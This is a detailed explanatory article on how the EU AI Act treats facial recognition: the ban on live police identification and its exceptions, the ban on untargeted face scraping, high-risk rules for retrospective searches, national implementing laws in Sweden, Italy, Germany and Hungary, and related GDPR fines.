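# Does the EU AI Act ban facial recognition?

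## The claim, and what the Act prohibits

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of facial recognition and allows most others. People often say that it bans facial recognition, and headlines such as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, which doesn't mention the police, make that easy to believe. Under the Act, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except in three situations that a member state can permit by passing a national law. Companies and public bodies may not build face databases by untargeted scraping, which means collecting face images automatically and in bulk from the internet or CCTV without aiming at particular people. The Act attaches duties to some of the uses it allows and leaves the rest to other laws, chiefly the GDPR,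 the EU's general data protection law.

### How face matching works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image, such as a camera frame, and converts it into a template. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describes a template as a mathematical representation of a person's salient features. In most current systems, a neural network computes the template as a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

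To compare two faces, the system calculates a similarity score from their templates. Whoever runs the system has to choose a threshold score above which it reports a match. Raising the threshold means the system flags fewer strangers who resemble the people it is looking for, but it also misses more of those people.

Comparing faces can serve two purposes, which the AI Act treats very differently. In verification, the system compares a face with one stored record to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. An airport e-gate does this when it checks a traveller's face against their passport photo. Article 3(36) uses the phrase "automated, one-to-one verification" in its current wording, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. In identification, there is no claimed identity to check, so the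 system compares one face with many records in a database to find out whose it is. Article 3(35) describes this purpose as "establishing the identity of a natural person".

The number of comparisons also makes a practical difference. Suppose a system mistakes one person for another once in every million comparisons. At an e-gate, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. If police use the same system to check each of 50,000 people entering a stadium against a list of 1,000 faces, it makes 50 million comparisons and produces about 50 false matches, each of which might lead an officer to stop someone.

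### Where the prohibitions sit in the Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 prohibits the uses and forms of supply that the EU considers unacceptable. The Act permits high-risk systems, the next tier down, subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Two lighter tiers cover systems that need only some transparency and systems that the Act barely regulates. A use that Article 5 does not prohibit can therefore still be regulated under the rest of the Act. The European Commission notes that most systems covered by an exception to a prohibition will count as high-risk.

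The first prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. The rules on penalties and enforcement followed on 2 August 2025, but people affected by a prohibited practice could already go to a national court in the six months between. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, added two prohibitions to the original eight, covering AI-generated intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These are due to come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment did not change the wording of the two prohibitions that concern facial recognition, Article 5(1)(h) on live identification and Article 5(1)(e) on scraping.

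Both provisions are short, and much of the detail about their meaning comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says its own examples are indicative and cannot replace an assessment of each case. It also says authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), dated two days after the prohibitions began to apply, approved the guidelines only as a draft and postponed their formal adoption until every language version was ready. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the complete set of translations to 29 July 2025.

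### Live identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits using "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems" for law enforcement in places that are open to the public. "Biometric" refers to measurable features of the body or of behaviour. The provision does not mention faces, and it can also cover systems that recognise people by their voice or their walk.

The EU explains why it singled out this use in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Live identification in public affects the private life of a large part of the population and can make people feel constantly watched, which may discourage them from joining a protest. Errors can affect some groups more than others. Police also act on a live match immediately, so they have little opportunity to check or correct it.

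The European Commission breaks the prohibition into five conditions:

1. the system performs remote biometric identification;
2. someone uses it, as opposed to making or selling it;
3. it works in real time;
4. the space is publicly accessible;
5. the purpose is law enforcement.

The prohibition applies only when all five conditions are met. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls it "narrowly tailored" because a system that fails to meet one condition usually falls into the high-risk tier instead.

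Article 3(41) defines remote identification as "identifying natural persons, without their active involvement, typically at a distance" by comparison with a reference database. Verification falls outside this definition because it only confirms a claimed identity. Some one-to-many systems, which compare a face with many records, fall outside it too. The European Commission gives the example of a power plant whose entrance camera compares each arriving face with a database of everyone allowed in. This system is not remote because the people it recognises have walked up to the camera to be let in. It is still not remote if, after refusing someone entry, it checks that person against a watchlist of terrorists. In a metro station, cameras on the walls or ceiling that identify passers-by are remote, but a ticket gate that passengers open with their faces is not. A sign announcing the cameras does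 not make passers-by actively involved, because they would have to consciously step in front of the device. A police officer's body camera can also count as remote, for instance when it films a demonstration of several hundred people without being aimed at anyone.

The Commission also counts following a person through a crowd as identification, even when the police want to know only which way a suspect is running. It infers this from the Act's exception for the "localisation" of suspects, which would have little point if the ban did not cover tracking.

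A system is real-time only if capture, comparison and identification "all occur without a significant delay". Article 3(42) also covers "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", so police cannot avoid the ban by holding each frame for a minute before running the search. The Act does not define a significant delay. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the condition in the same way.

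The Commission illustrates the difference with a concert. If the system screens every visitor at the entrance on arrival, it works in real time. If the organisers only film the entrance, and investigators run the recording through the system after something happens during the show, the identification is retrospective. The Act calls this "post" remote biometric identification and does not prohibit it. The Commission says the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances, when an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and sends the picture straight to a database.

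Under the rule of thumb, whether a delay is significant depends on how long people stay in a place. A ten-minute delay might be significant in a metro station, which passengers cross in a few minutes, but not in a stadium, where football fans sit for two hours. The clause against circumvention should cover a police force that deliberately adds such a delay. How the Act applies is much less certain when the delay has an ordinary technical cause.

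A publicly accessible space is a "physical place accessible to an undetermined number of natural persons", regardless of who owns it or what conditions apply to entry, such as a ticket or minimum age. Shops, restaurants, stadiums, doctors' waiting rooms, trains and parks all qualify in principle. Websites and chat rooms do not, because they are not physical. Workplaces that admit only staff with a badge normally fall outside the definition, as do prisons and border checkpoints. One building can contain both kinds of space. For example, an airport's common areas are publicly accessible, but its passport control zone is not. A place's status can also change during the day. The European Commission gives the example of a park inside a gated residence, which is publicly accessible only during the hours when it is open to everyone.

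The last condition depends on what the system is for. Article 3(46) defines law enforcement as "activities carried out by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf" to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes, or to carry out sentences. This includes protecting public security before anyone has committed an offence, so a police operation at a football match qualifies. It does not cover all police work. In certain member states, the search for a vulnerable missing person is an administrative matter when nobody suspects a crime, and the GDPR then governs the use of live facial recognition instead. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security.

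The words "on their behalf" extend the ban to private firms. A public transport company, a sports federation or a bank can fall under it when the police delegate a task to it or ask for its help in a specific case. For the ban to apply, the European Commission requires that the authorities give instructions on all the major aspects of the work and supervise it. A bank that looks for fraudsters for its own purposes is not engaged in law enforcement, even though fraud is a crime.

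Article 5(1)(h) prohibits only use, while the other seven original prohibitions also cover supply. A company may therefore develop a live identification system and sell it in the EU, even to a police force in a country that has no law allowing its use. Freshfields attributes this to the exceptions, since police who may lawfully use such systems must be able to obtain them. Installing a system is also allowed. The Commission gives the example of a city whose police install cameras capable of live facial recognition near places of worship, pharmacies and bars popular with LGBT+ people. Installing the cameras does not break the Act, but using them to identify passers-by indiscriminately does. The Act's research exemption does not cover trials in the street, so a municipality that tests the technology on volunteers during carnival must follow the Act's rules.

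### Police cameras in a shopping mall

The Bundesnetzagentur illustrates Article 5(1)(h) with a single example, in which police install mobile cameras with AI-based facial recognition in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

The cameras compare shoppers' faces with images of wanted people, and the shoppers do nothing to take part, so this is remote identification. The police run the system themselves, which counts as use. The regulator does not mention timing, but it gives the example under the heading of real-time identification, so the cameras must be checking faces as people walk past. A mall is usually private property, but it counts as publicly accessible because anybody can walk in. Looking for wanted people is law enforcement. All the conditions are met, so the ban applies unless a national law allows one of the exceptions and the search meets its terms.

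Changing one fact at a time shows how much each condition matters.

| Change to the example | Condition that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mall staff open a stockroom door by looking into a camera | Remote identification | Outside the ban |
| Police install the cameras but leave face matching switched off | Use | Outside the ban |
| Police search the recordings for a suspect the next day | Real time | Outside the ban, but high-risk |
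| The cameras watch a warehouse that only staff with badges can enter | Publicly accessible space | Outside the ban, but high-risk |
| The mall runs the cameras for itself, to spot known shoplifters | Law enforcement | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

The European Commission gives a similar example. Article 5(1)(h) does not cover a mall that uses live facial recognition to find shoplifters on its own behalf. If the police have entrusted the mall with the search, the ban applies, even if the cameras, shoppers and list of faces are the same. No exception is available, because the Act does not allow one for shoplifting.

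The Commission does not settle the case between these two, in which a mall sets up its own system and then passes every match to the police. If acting "on behalf of" the police requires their instructions and supervision, the mall seems to stay outside the ban as long as the police only accept what it sends. The argument that it is outside the ban weakens the more the police shape the list of faces or decide where the cameras go.

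### Scraping faces to build a database

Identification needs a database to search. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that build or enlarge a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV. As the Future of Privacy Forum observes, this prohibition concerns acts that come before facial recognition itself.

The provision is in some ways much broader than the ban on live identification. It covers both the company that supplies a scraping system and the organisation that uses it. It applies to private firms and public authorities, whatever they want the database for, and member states cannot pass laws creating exceptions.

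The scope of the ban depends mostly on the word "untargeted". The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can without looking for anyone in particular. Its main example is an unnamed company, much like the American face-search firm Clearview AI, that collects faces from social media along with each picture's web address and sometimes the person's name. The company turns the faces into templates, and customers can upload a photo to check for a match. People who posted the pictures themselves did not agree to appear in such a database just by doing so. The ban applies even if the scraper respects a website's opt-out file for automated crawlers. It also applies if a company collects images of one group of people after another and ends up with the same database.

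Much scraping falls outside the prohibition. A police force may use a crawler to look for one criminal, or for pictures of victims that human traffickers have posted online, because it is then searching for particular people. The Commission also treats a search engine that takes one photo and looks for the same face across the web as targeted scraping, and doubts whether its results amount to a database. The prohibition also excludes collections of voice samples and collections made without AI. That last limit could matter, because a simple crawler can download every picture on a site without detecting faces.

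The Commission's position on AI training data is harder to follow. The Commission says that a database falls under the ban if it *can* be used for facial recognition, even when that is not its only purpose. But it excludes collections of faces that developers use to train or test AI models without identifying the people in them, even though someone could often search a large training set for a face with little extra work. The Commission generally prefers to read the ban narrowly, which suggests that such sets fall outside it, but a court might give more weight to the first statement.

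Article 5(1)(e) also does not apply to a company that finished its database before 2 February 2025 and has not used AI to scrape more faces since. Data protection law still applies, and the European Commission considers that this law provides no legal basis for untargeted scraping of this kind. The AI Act adds the power to act against the supplier of a scraping tool before anyone has used it to collect a face.

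### Related prohibitions and fines

Article 5 also restricts emotion recognition at work and in education. It restricts biometric categorisation too, which here means using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions. Neither restriction prevents anyone from using a face to identify a person, because both concern what software infers about people.

Prohibited practices carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. These maximums may not apply to police, because each member state decides whether, and how far, its public authorities can be fined. For EU institutions and agencies, the maximum is €1.5 million. The ban on live facial recognition in Article 5(1)(h) covers only use for law enforcement, mostly by police, so a €35 million fine is a more realistic threat to a company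 that scrapes facial images than to a police force that breaks that ban.

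## The exceptions, and the countries that use them

Article 5(1)(h) lets police use live facial recognition in public for three purposes, and only where "strictly necessary". Each exception depends on a national enabling law, which must name the purposes the country accepts. In a country without such a law, the police ban has no exceptions, even for a kidnapped child or an imminent terrorist attack. Italy had no such law in March 2026, when the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, pointed out that only retrospective identification could be used there.

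### What police may search for

**Victims and missing people.** Police may carry out a "targeted search for specific victims" of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also search for missing people, even those who are not victims of a crime.

To qualify, a threat to someone's life or physical safety must be "specific, substantial and imminent". For a terrorist attack, a "genuine and foreseeable" threat is enough. Danger to property alone does not qualify. Under Recital 33 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*), serious disruption of critical infrastructure can qualify, but only if it puts people in imminent danger, for instance by cutting off basic supplies.

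**Suspects.** Police may locate or identify someone they suspect of a crime in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence. The offence must appear in Annex II of the Act, and its maximum sentence in the country concerned must be at least four years. Annex II lists sixteen kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, but not ordinary theft or fraud. The EU took the sixteen from the list of 32 it uses for the European arrest warrant.

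Since each country sets its own maximum sentences, the same crime can justify a live search in one country but not in another. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary considerably for this reason.

Whichever purpose applies, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", not to find out who is in a crowd. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this restriction does not apply when police are trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

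Under recital 33, officers carrying out an ordinary identity check can use a database to identify someone who refuses to give a name or cannot give one because of an injury. They do not need the prior authorisation that a live search requires.

### The safeguards, step by step

Suppose police believe a kidnapper is taking a girl through a railway station, and they want to compare the faces of passing travellers with her photograph.

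1. **Enabling law.** National law must already allow searches for abduction victims and set out who can request, approve and supervise them. For searches for suspects, it must also specify the offences. The government has to send these rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them. They may be stricter than the AI Act but not more permissive.

2. **Impact assessment.** The police must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. They describe how long and how often they will use it, which groups it will affect, what harm it could cause and how people will oversee it. This comes on top of any assessment that data protection law requires. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Commission had yet to publish a template.

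3. **Registration.** The police enter the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may do this after they start, as long as they do it without undue delay. The Act does not allow them to postpone the impact assessment in the same way.

4. **Authorisation.** A judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use in advance. It needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the search in time, area and the people it concerns. In the example, the request would name the station, the hours and the girl.

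5. **Emergencies.** Police may start without approval in a justified emergency, but must request it within 24 hours. The Commission accepts this only where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible", as the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

6. **Refusal.** If the authority says no, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Deletion cannot undo everything, since officers may already have stopped and questioned somebody.

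7. **Human checks.** The police may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, on the strength of a match alone. Two trained people must confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

8. **Reporting.** The police notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and it publishes annual reports of its own based on combined national data.

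The national reports will include the number of authorisation decisions and their results, so readers should be able to see if an authority almost never refuses a request. Outsiders will probably learn much less about individual searches, because neither the notifications nor the Commission's reports may contain sensitive operational data.

### Sweden and Italy

The Swedish parliament voted in May 2026 to let police use live facial recognition under a new act due to take effect on 1 July. Italy's rules are in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the decree appeared in issue 214 of the Official Gazette on 15 September and applied from 30 September. *IA*, on the legal website Studio Cataldi, gives the same starting date.

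The two countries have used the exceptions differently. The Swedish column below follows the parliament's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The Italian column describes the text the cabinet approved on 4 August.

| | The most the AI Act allows | Sweden | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person | Suspected victims of kidnapping, trafficking or exploitation; missing people only if police suspect a crime against them | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing people |
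| Threats | Imminent threat to life or physical safety; present or foreseeable terrorist attack | A specific person who is about to commit a serious, dangerous crime | Specific, serious threats, such as a terrorist attack or a danger to life |
| Suspects | Annex II offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Serious crime that can carry four years or more | Separate rules for criminal proceedings |
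| Approval | Judicial or independent administrative authority | Prosecutor or court | Prosecutor, for threats and for missing people and victims |

Sweden's law permits less than the Act in two respects. Police may not use live facial recognition to find a missing person unless they suspect a crime. They may also use it against a threat only if they are looking for a particular person, so they could not scan a square for an attacker they know nothing about.

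For suspects, the Riksdag's summary mentions only the sentence threshold, which can also be met where the crime is an attempt, preparation or conspiracy. The crime must still be on the list in Annex II. Aggravated theft, for instance, is not on it and so cannot justify a live search, however long the possible sentence.

Article 8 of the Italian decree covers threats, missing people and victims. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explains, a police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of a central service applies to the public prosecutor for authorisation. It lasts for a specific event or for as long as strictly necessary, up to fifteen days, and the prosecutor can extend it for another fifteen. The authorisation must define the area and specify the people police are looking for.

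Police must compare faces with a database that they build for that one search. They must delete it when the authorisation runs out, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). They may use existing police archives or images they obtained lawfully, but not a mass of pictures from the internet.

Italian police can begin a search in an emergency after telling the prosecutor, orally if necessary. They then have 24 hours to apply for approval, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide, so a search could run for two days before anyone approves it. The AI Act sets a deadline for the request but none for the answer, so the Italian rule is stricter on that point.

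The choice of a prosecutor is more controversial. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure, a judge who is not a party to the case grants this kind of authorisation, whereas the prosecutor represents one side. A parliamentary committee had proposed the wider term "magistrate", but Cimmarusti reports in *Real-time facial recognition* that the government kept the prosecutor for live use. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that prosecutors and judges would share control of the police systems, but did not explain exactly how.

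It is unclear whether a prosecutor counts as a "judicial authority" under the AI Act. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government, which supports Italy's choice. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in the Estonian case *Prokuratuur*, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not neutral enough to authorise access to phone records. That case concerned a different EU law, and its reasoning fits a search for a suspect better than a search for a missing child, where there may be nobody to prosecute.

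Federica Paolucci of Bocconi University told the Camera dei deputati (2026), Italy's lower house, that Italian judges can refuse to apply a national rule that contradicts directly effective EU law, and can refer the question to the Court of Justice. She added that if the decree conflicts with the AI Act, the government might also have exceeded its powers under the Italian constitution, because parliament had authorised it to write a decree consistent with the Act.

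Italy's data protection authority had a different concern, about which data police must delete. In Opinion 531 of 14 July, it endorsed the draft subject to conditions. The draft required police to delete everything they had collected without proper authorisation, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The authority wanted the law to define which cases this exception covers, but the text approved on 4 August still did not. The exception might only let police keep the photograph of the missing person that they started with, or it might also let them keep images of passers-by that the AI Act requires them to discard. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that this question was one reason the decree took so long to reach the Official Gazette.

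### Seven days of faces: the Article 10 dispute

The most disputed part of the decree was Article 10, on retrospective identification. It allows police to add facial recognition software to existing surveillance cameras, but they can switch it on only after a crime and only to identify people they already suspect. The June draft went further. At places and events with public order concerns, it let police keep every visitor's biometric data for seven days in case a crime occurred.

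Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected that this meant storing the faces of everyone at stadiums, concerts and political demonstrations, though none of them was under suspicion. Padella argued that the draft evaded the Act's ban on untargeted scraping merely by postponing recognition until after a crime.

Whether that is right depends on what the police store. If the cameras turn each face into a template at the entrance, the police have a searchable database of everyone who attended, which is close to what Article 5(1)(e) is meant to prevent. For the ban to apply, a court would still have to accept that filming people at a gate is "scraping". If the police store only video, and create templates only after a crime, the practice looks more like ordinary CCTV.

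The government changed the draft on 4 August, after a dispute between two governing parties and remarks from Brussels that Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) had reported five days earlier. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists a ban on permanent biometric archives and the deletion of images after seven days among the new guarantees. The new draft therefore seems to keep the seven-day period, but as a limit on how long images can be stored. Police must also ask a prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of switching on the software, which the original Article 10 did not require. If the prosecutor refuses, they must stop using the software and delete the data, unless it is evidence of a crime.

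Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, observes that these restrictions are real but leave the basic design in place. They also fall short of what some critics wanted. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission published by the Camera dei deputati, had asked parliament to remove Article 10. It also called for an annual report to parliament and for drug trafficking to be excluded from the offences that justify live identification.

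### Germany's unfinished bill

In July 2026 the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, approved a bill that would let the federal police use live facial recognition when there is urgent danger to the state or to an individual. The bill replaces the 1994 rules for the force, which has 55,000 officers, and also covers drones and automated threat detection in video.

The Bundestag's approval did not by itself give the federal police an exception they could use. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that members voted by standing up, without an exact count, after some had left. The investigative outlet Correctiv concluded from video that fewer than the necessary 316 members were present. A repeat vote could take place after the summer recess at the earliest, and Biometric Update expected the same result because the governing parties have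 enough seats. The bill would then go to the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states.

Even if the German bill becomes law, its phrase "danger to the state" may conflict with the AI Act. The Act's exception for threats covers terrorist attacks and danger to people's lives or physical safety. A threat to an empty government building would endanger state property, but the exception would not cover it unless the threat amounted to terrorism or put somebody at risk. German police would have to apply the law within those limits.

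### Hungary and the Pride marches

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament extended an existing facial recognition system to every infraction, rather than passing a law to use one of the exceptions. Infractions are minor offences such as jaywalking, and police could previously use the system only for those punishable by detention. The same day, parliament effectively banned LGBTQI+ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride and made attending one an infraction. The changes applied from 15 April.

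*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that this breaks the ban on live identification. In the standard procedure, police send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, where two experts must independently confirm a match. For infractions, police can connect directly to the institute's system. It converts the picture into a template, compares it with a register drawn from sources such as identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which might be the suspect.

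EDRi argues that whether the system's use is retrospective depends on the time between filming people and identifying them. The argument for calling it retrospective is that the system analyses still images, which police have to take before they can search. But police commonly film demonstrations and, as EDRi understands the law, can start infraction proceedings on the spot. They could send in a frame from their video and identify a marcher who is still in the street.

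Under the European Commission's rule of thumb for a significant delay, that search would be live, but one made the next day would not. EDRi had not established which kind of search the police carry out. It had filed a freedom of information request to check its assumptions and asked the EU's AI Office to obtain the technical details. EDRi also argues that the law is unlawful because it does not rule out immediate searches. That argument is weaker, because Article 5(1)(h) prohibits a use, and a law permitting both kinds of search does not show that police have carried out the prohibited kind.

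Hungary could also argue that infractions are not crimes, so pursuing them is not law enforcement. EDRi points out that Hungarian data protection law treats infractions and crimes alike, and that European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label. Organising a banned assembly is also a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and a camera used to find organisers films everyone else too.

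If the searches count as live identification for law enforcement, none of the exceptions applies. Marchers are neither missing nor a threat to life, and a one-year maximum sentence is far below the four-year threshold.

Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban, and most estimates put the crowd above 100,000. Police later said they would not take action against those who attended. About a year after the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority in the EU had announced enforcement action over any prohibited practice.

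### Are the exceptions too wide?

Critics writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, have called the exceptions vague. Asress Gikay, a legal scholar, opposes a complete ban and favours regulating police use step by step. Gikay and the critics disagree about whether a law can allow a few searches without making routine surveillance easier.

Some of the wording is loose, and police and courts could disagree for a long time about when a terrorist attack is "foreseeable". The exception for suspects is more precise because it relies on a list of offences and a sentence threshold. Where the wording is vague, its effect depends on the authority that approves each search, so the argument over Italian prosecutors matters in other countries too.

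A complete ban would avoid that problem, but it would also stop police from using live recognition to look for an abducted child whose photograph they have, which is the strongest case for an exception. Even then, the system must scan every passer-by to find one person, and no authorisation procedure changes that. If 100,000 people a day walk through a station, a fifteen-day Italian authorisation could involve 1.5 million scans. With a single face on the list and one false match per million comparisons, the system would wrongly flag only one or two people. The rule about targeted individuals therefore greatly limits errors without reducing the number of people the police scan.

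Evidence from actual use could eventually help settle the argument. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported on 1 October that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance as live recognition spread in Europe. Laws that permit searches are little guide to how often police carry them out. Sweden's law was due to take effect in July 2026 and Italy's applied from the end of September, so neither country can report on a full year of use before 2027.

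## Facial recognition that the ban does not cover

Outside its two prohibitions, the AI Act treats some facial recognition as high-risk and leaves some almost unregulated. Other laws can still forbid uses the Act allows. The European Commission explains in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national rules.

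### Police searches of recorded footage

Suppose a camera films a burglar, and the next day police compare the burglar's face with their photo archive. Article 5(1)(h) does not apply because the identification is retrospective. The system is still high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers all remote biometric identification, including by private users and on private property.

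Anyone who uses a high-risk system must have competent people oversee it and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26(10), which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 26*, adds rules for police. When they use retrospective identification in a "targeted search" for a suspect or a convicted person, they must ask a judicial or administrative authority for authorisation, either in advance or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". The Commission counts the 48 hours from when they start using the system.

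These rules are looser than those for live searches. Any crime, even shoplifting, can justify a retrospective search if the search is strictly necessary to investigate it. Police can start the search and request approval afterwards, even when there is no emergency. An administrative authority that approves the search need not be independent, as long as its decision is binding and a court can review it. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. In the European Commission's view, they may keep CCTV footage they obtained lawfully, but not the matches they found in it.

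Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Commission distinguishes this from tracing the movements of a suspect they already have. After a stabbing, for example, police can compare the attacker's face from CCTV footage with national and EU databases without authorisation. Once they have a suspect, they need authorisation to search recordings from nearby stations for that person's face to find out where the suspect went.

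This exemption is wide, because investigators probably want facial recognition most often to put a name to a face from a crime scene. In one of the Commission's examples, an airport uses pictures from social media to search its camera system for someone the police are already looking for. The Commission treats the search as initial identification until the system finds a match. That fits its own distinction badly, because the police want to know where the person is. A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly, because it removes a safeguard.

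Searches for missing people and victims do not need authorisation either. But under Article 26(10), police may not run untargeted searches that are unconnected to any crime, criminal case, threat of crime or particular missing person. Police could not run a weekend of city-centre footage through the software to see whether any offenders turned up, or scan everyone in a recording of a demonstration without a suspect in mind. They must also record each use in the police file and, as with live searches, may not arrest someone based only on a match.

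Some police software that compares faces falls outside these rules. Investigators may use it to group appearances of the same person in footage from a crime scene and work out what happened. As long as they do not match the faces against an external database, the Commission considers this neither remote identification nor high-risk.

### Do retrospective searches need a national law?

EDRi's guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), argued that police could use retrospective identification only in countries that had updated their laws to meet the Act's conditions, and that the practice was "de-facto banned" until then. The Act does not support this. Article 5 requires an enabling law for live searches, but Article 26(10), which covers retrospective searches, does not require one, though it allows member states to pass stricter laws.

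EDRi is right that police need a legal basis, but the requirement comes from the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680), the police counterpart of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Recital 94* page summarises the directive as allowing police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and "where authorised by Union or Member State law". An existing law can be enough, so a country whose police already had a valid basis for searching photo archives did not have to pass a new one because of the AI Act.

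Some countries may still need to decide who will grant authorisations under Article 26(10). The Commission suggests they could use existing court procedures, such as those for intercepting communications.

The directive can bar police from using facial recognition even where the AI Act does not. In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for unlawfully using Clearview AI to identify people. The authority applied the Swedish law that implements the directive, four years before the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect.

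### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 26(10), which requires police to seek authorisation for retrospective searches and prohibits untargeted ones. Neither rule applies to police until December 2027.

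Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to make systems already on the market comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. This grace period covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies, so if a company sells one copy before December 2027, later buyers of the same design benefit too. On a literal reading, a police force could buy such software in 2028 and use it without the authorisation the Act requires until August 2030.

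Private users have no such deadline. A shop that uses a design on the market before December 2027 can remain exempt from the high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly.

The delay matters for the dispute over Hungary's Pride marches. If police identify a marcher from video the next day, probably neither Article 5 nor Article 26(10) currently prohibits the search. Anyone objecting would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive or fundamental rights. Member states can also act before the EU deadline, as Italy did when its police decree required a prosecutor's authorisation for retrospective searches.

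### Shops, stadiums and face-search companies

The ban on police use does not cover a shop that uses ceiling cameras to spot known shoplifters for its own purposes, but the shop's system is high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply to the system, the shop will have to tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

The GDPR already restricts the shop much more. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. A shop cannot realistically get consent from everyone who walks past its cameras, and putting a sign at the door does not count as consent.

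According to Recital 39 of the AI Act, national data protection authorities have already prohibited remote identification outside law enforcement in some cases. Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning customers to find people whom courts had barred from its shops. But the recital also mentions the GDPR's exceptions, and in 2019 Denmark's authority allowed the football club Brøndby IF to use facial recognition to find banned fans at its stadium. EDRi therefore goes too far in concluding that the Act regards all remote identification outside law enforcement as already banned.

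How the AI Act treats facial recognition at a stadium also depends on where the cameras are. If fans have to step in front of a camera at the gate, the European Commission does not regard the system as remote, even when it checks them against a list of banned people, so the rules on remote identification neither prohibit it nor make it high-risk. If the club uses cameras on the walls or ceiling to identify offenders after a fight, the system is high-risk.

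A fan who must face the camera or miss the match is actively involved in the Commission's sense, but has hardly made a free choice. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a facial recognition gate that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category could still be unlawful.

**Clearview AI.** Four European data protection authorities have fined Clearview over its face database, finding that it had unlawfully processed the biometric data of people in their countries. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied with its order. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

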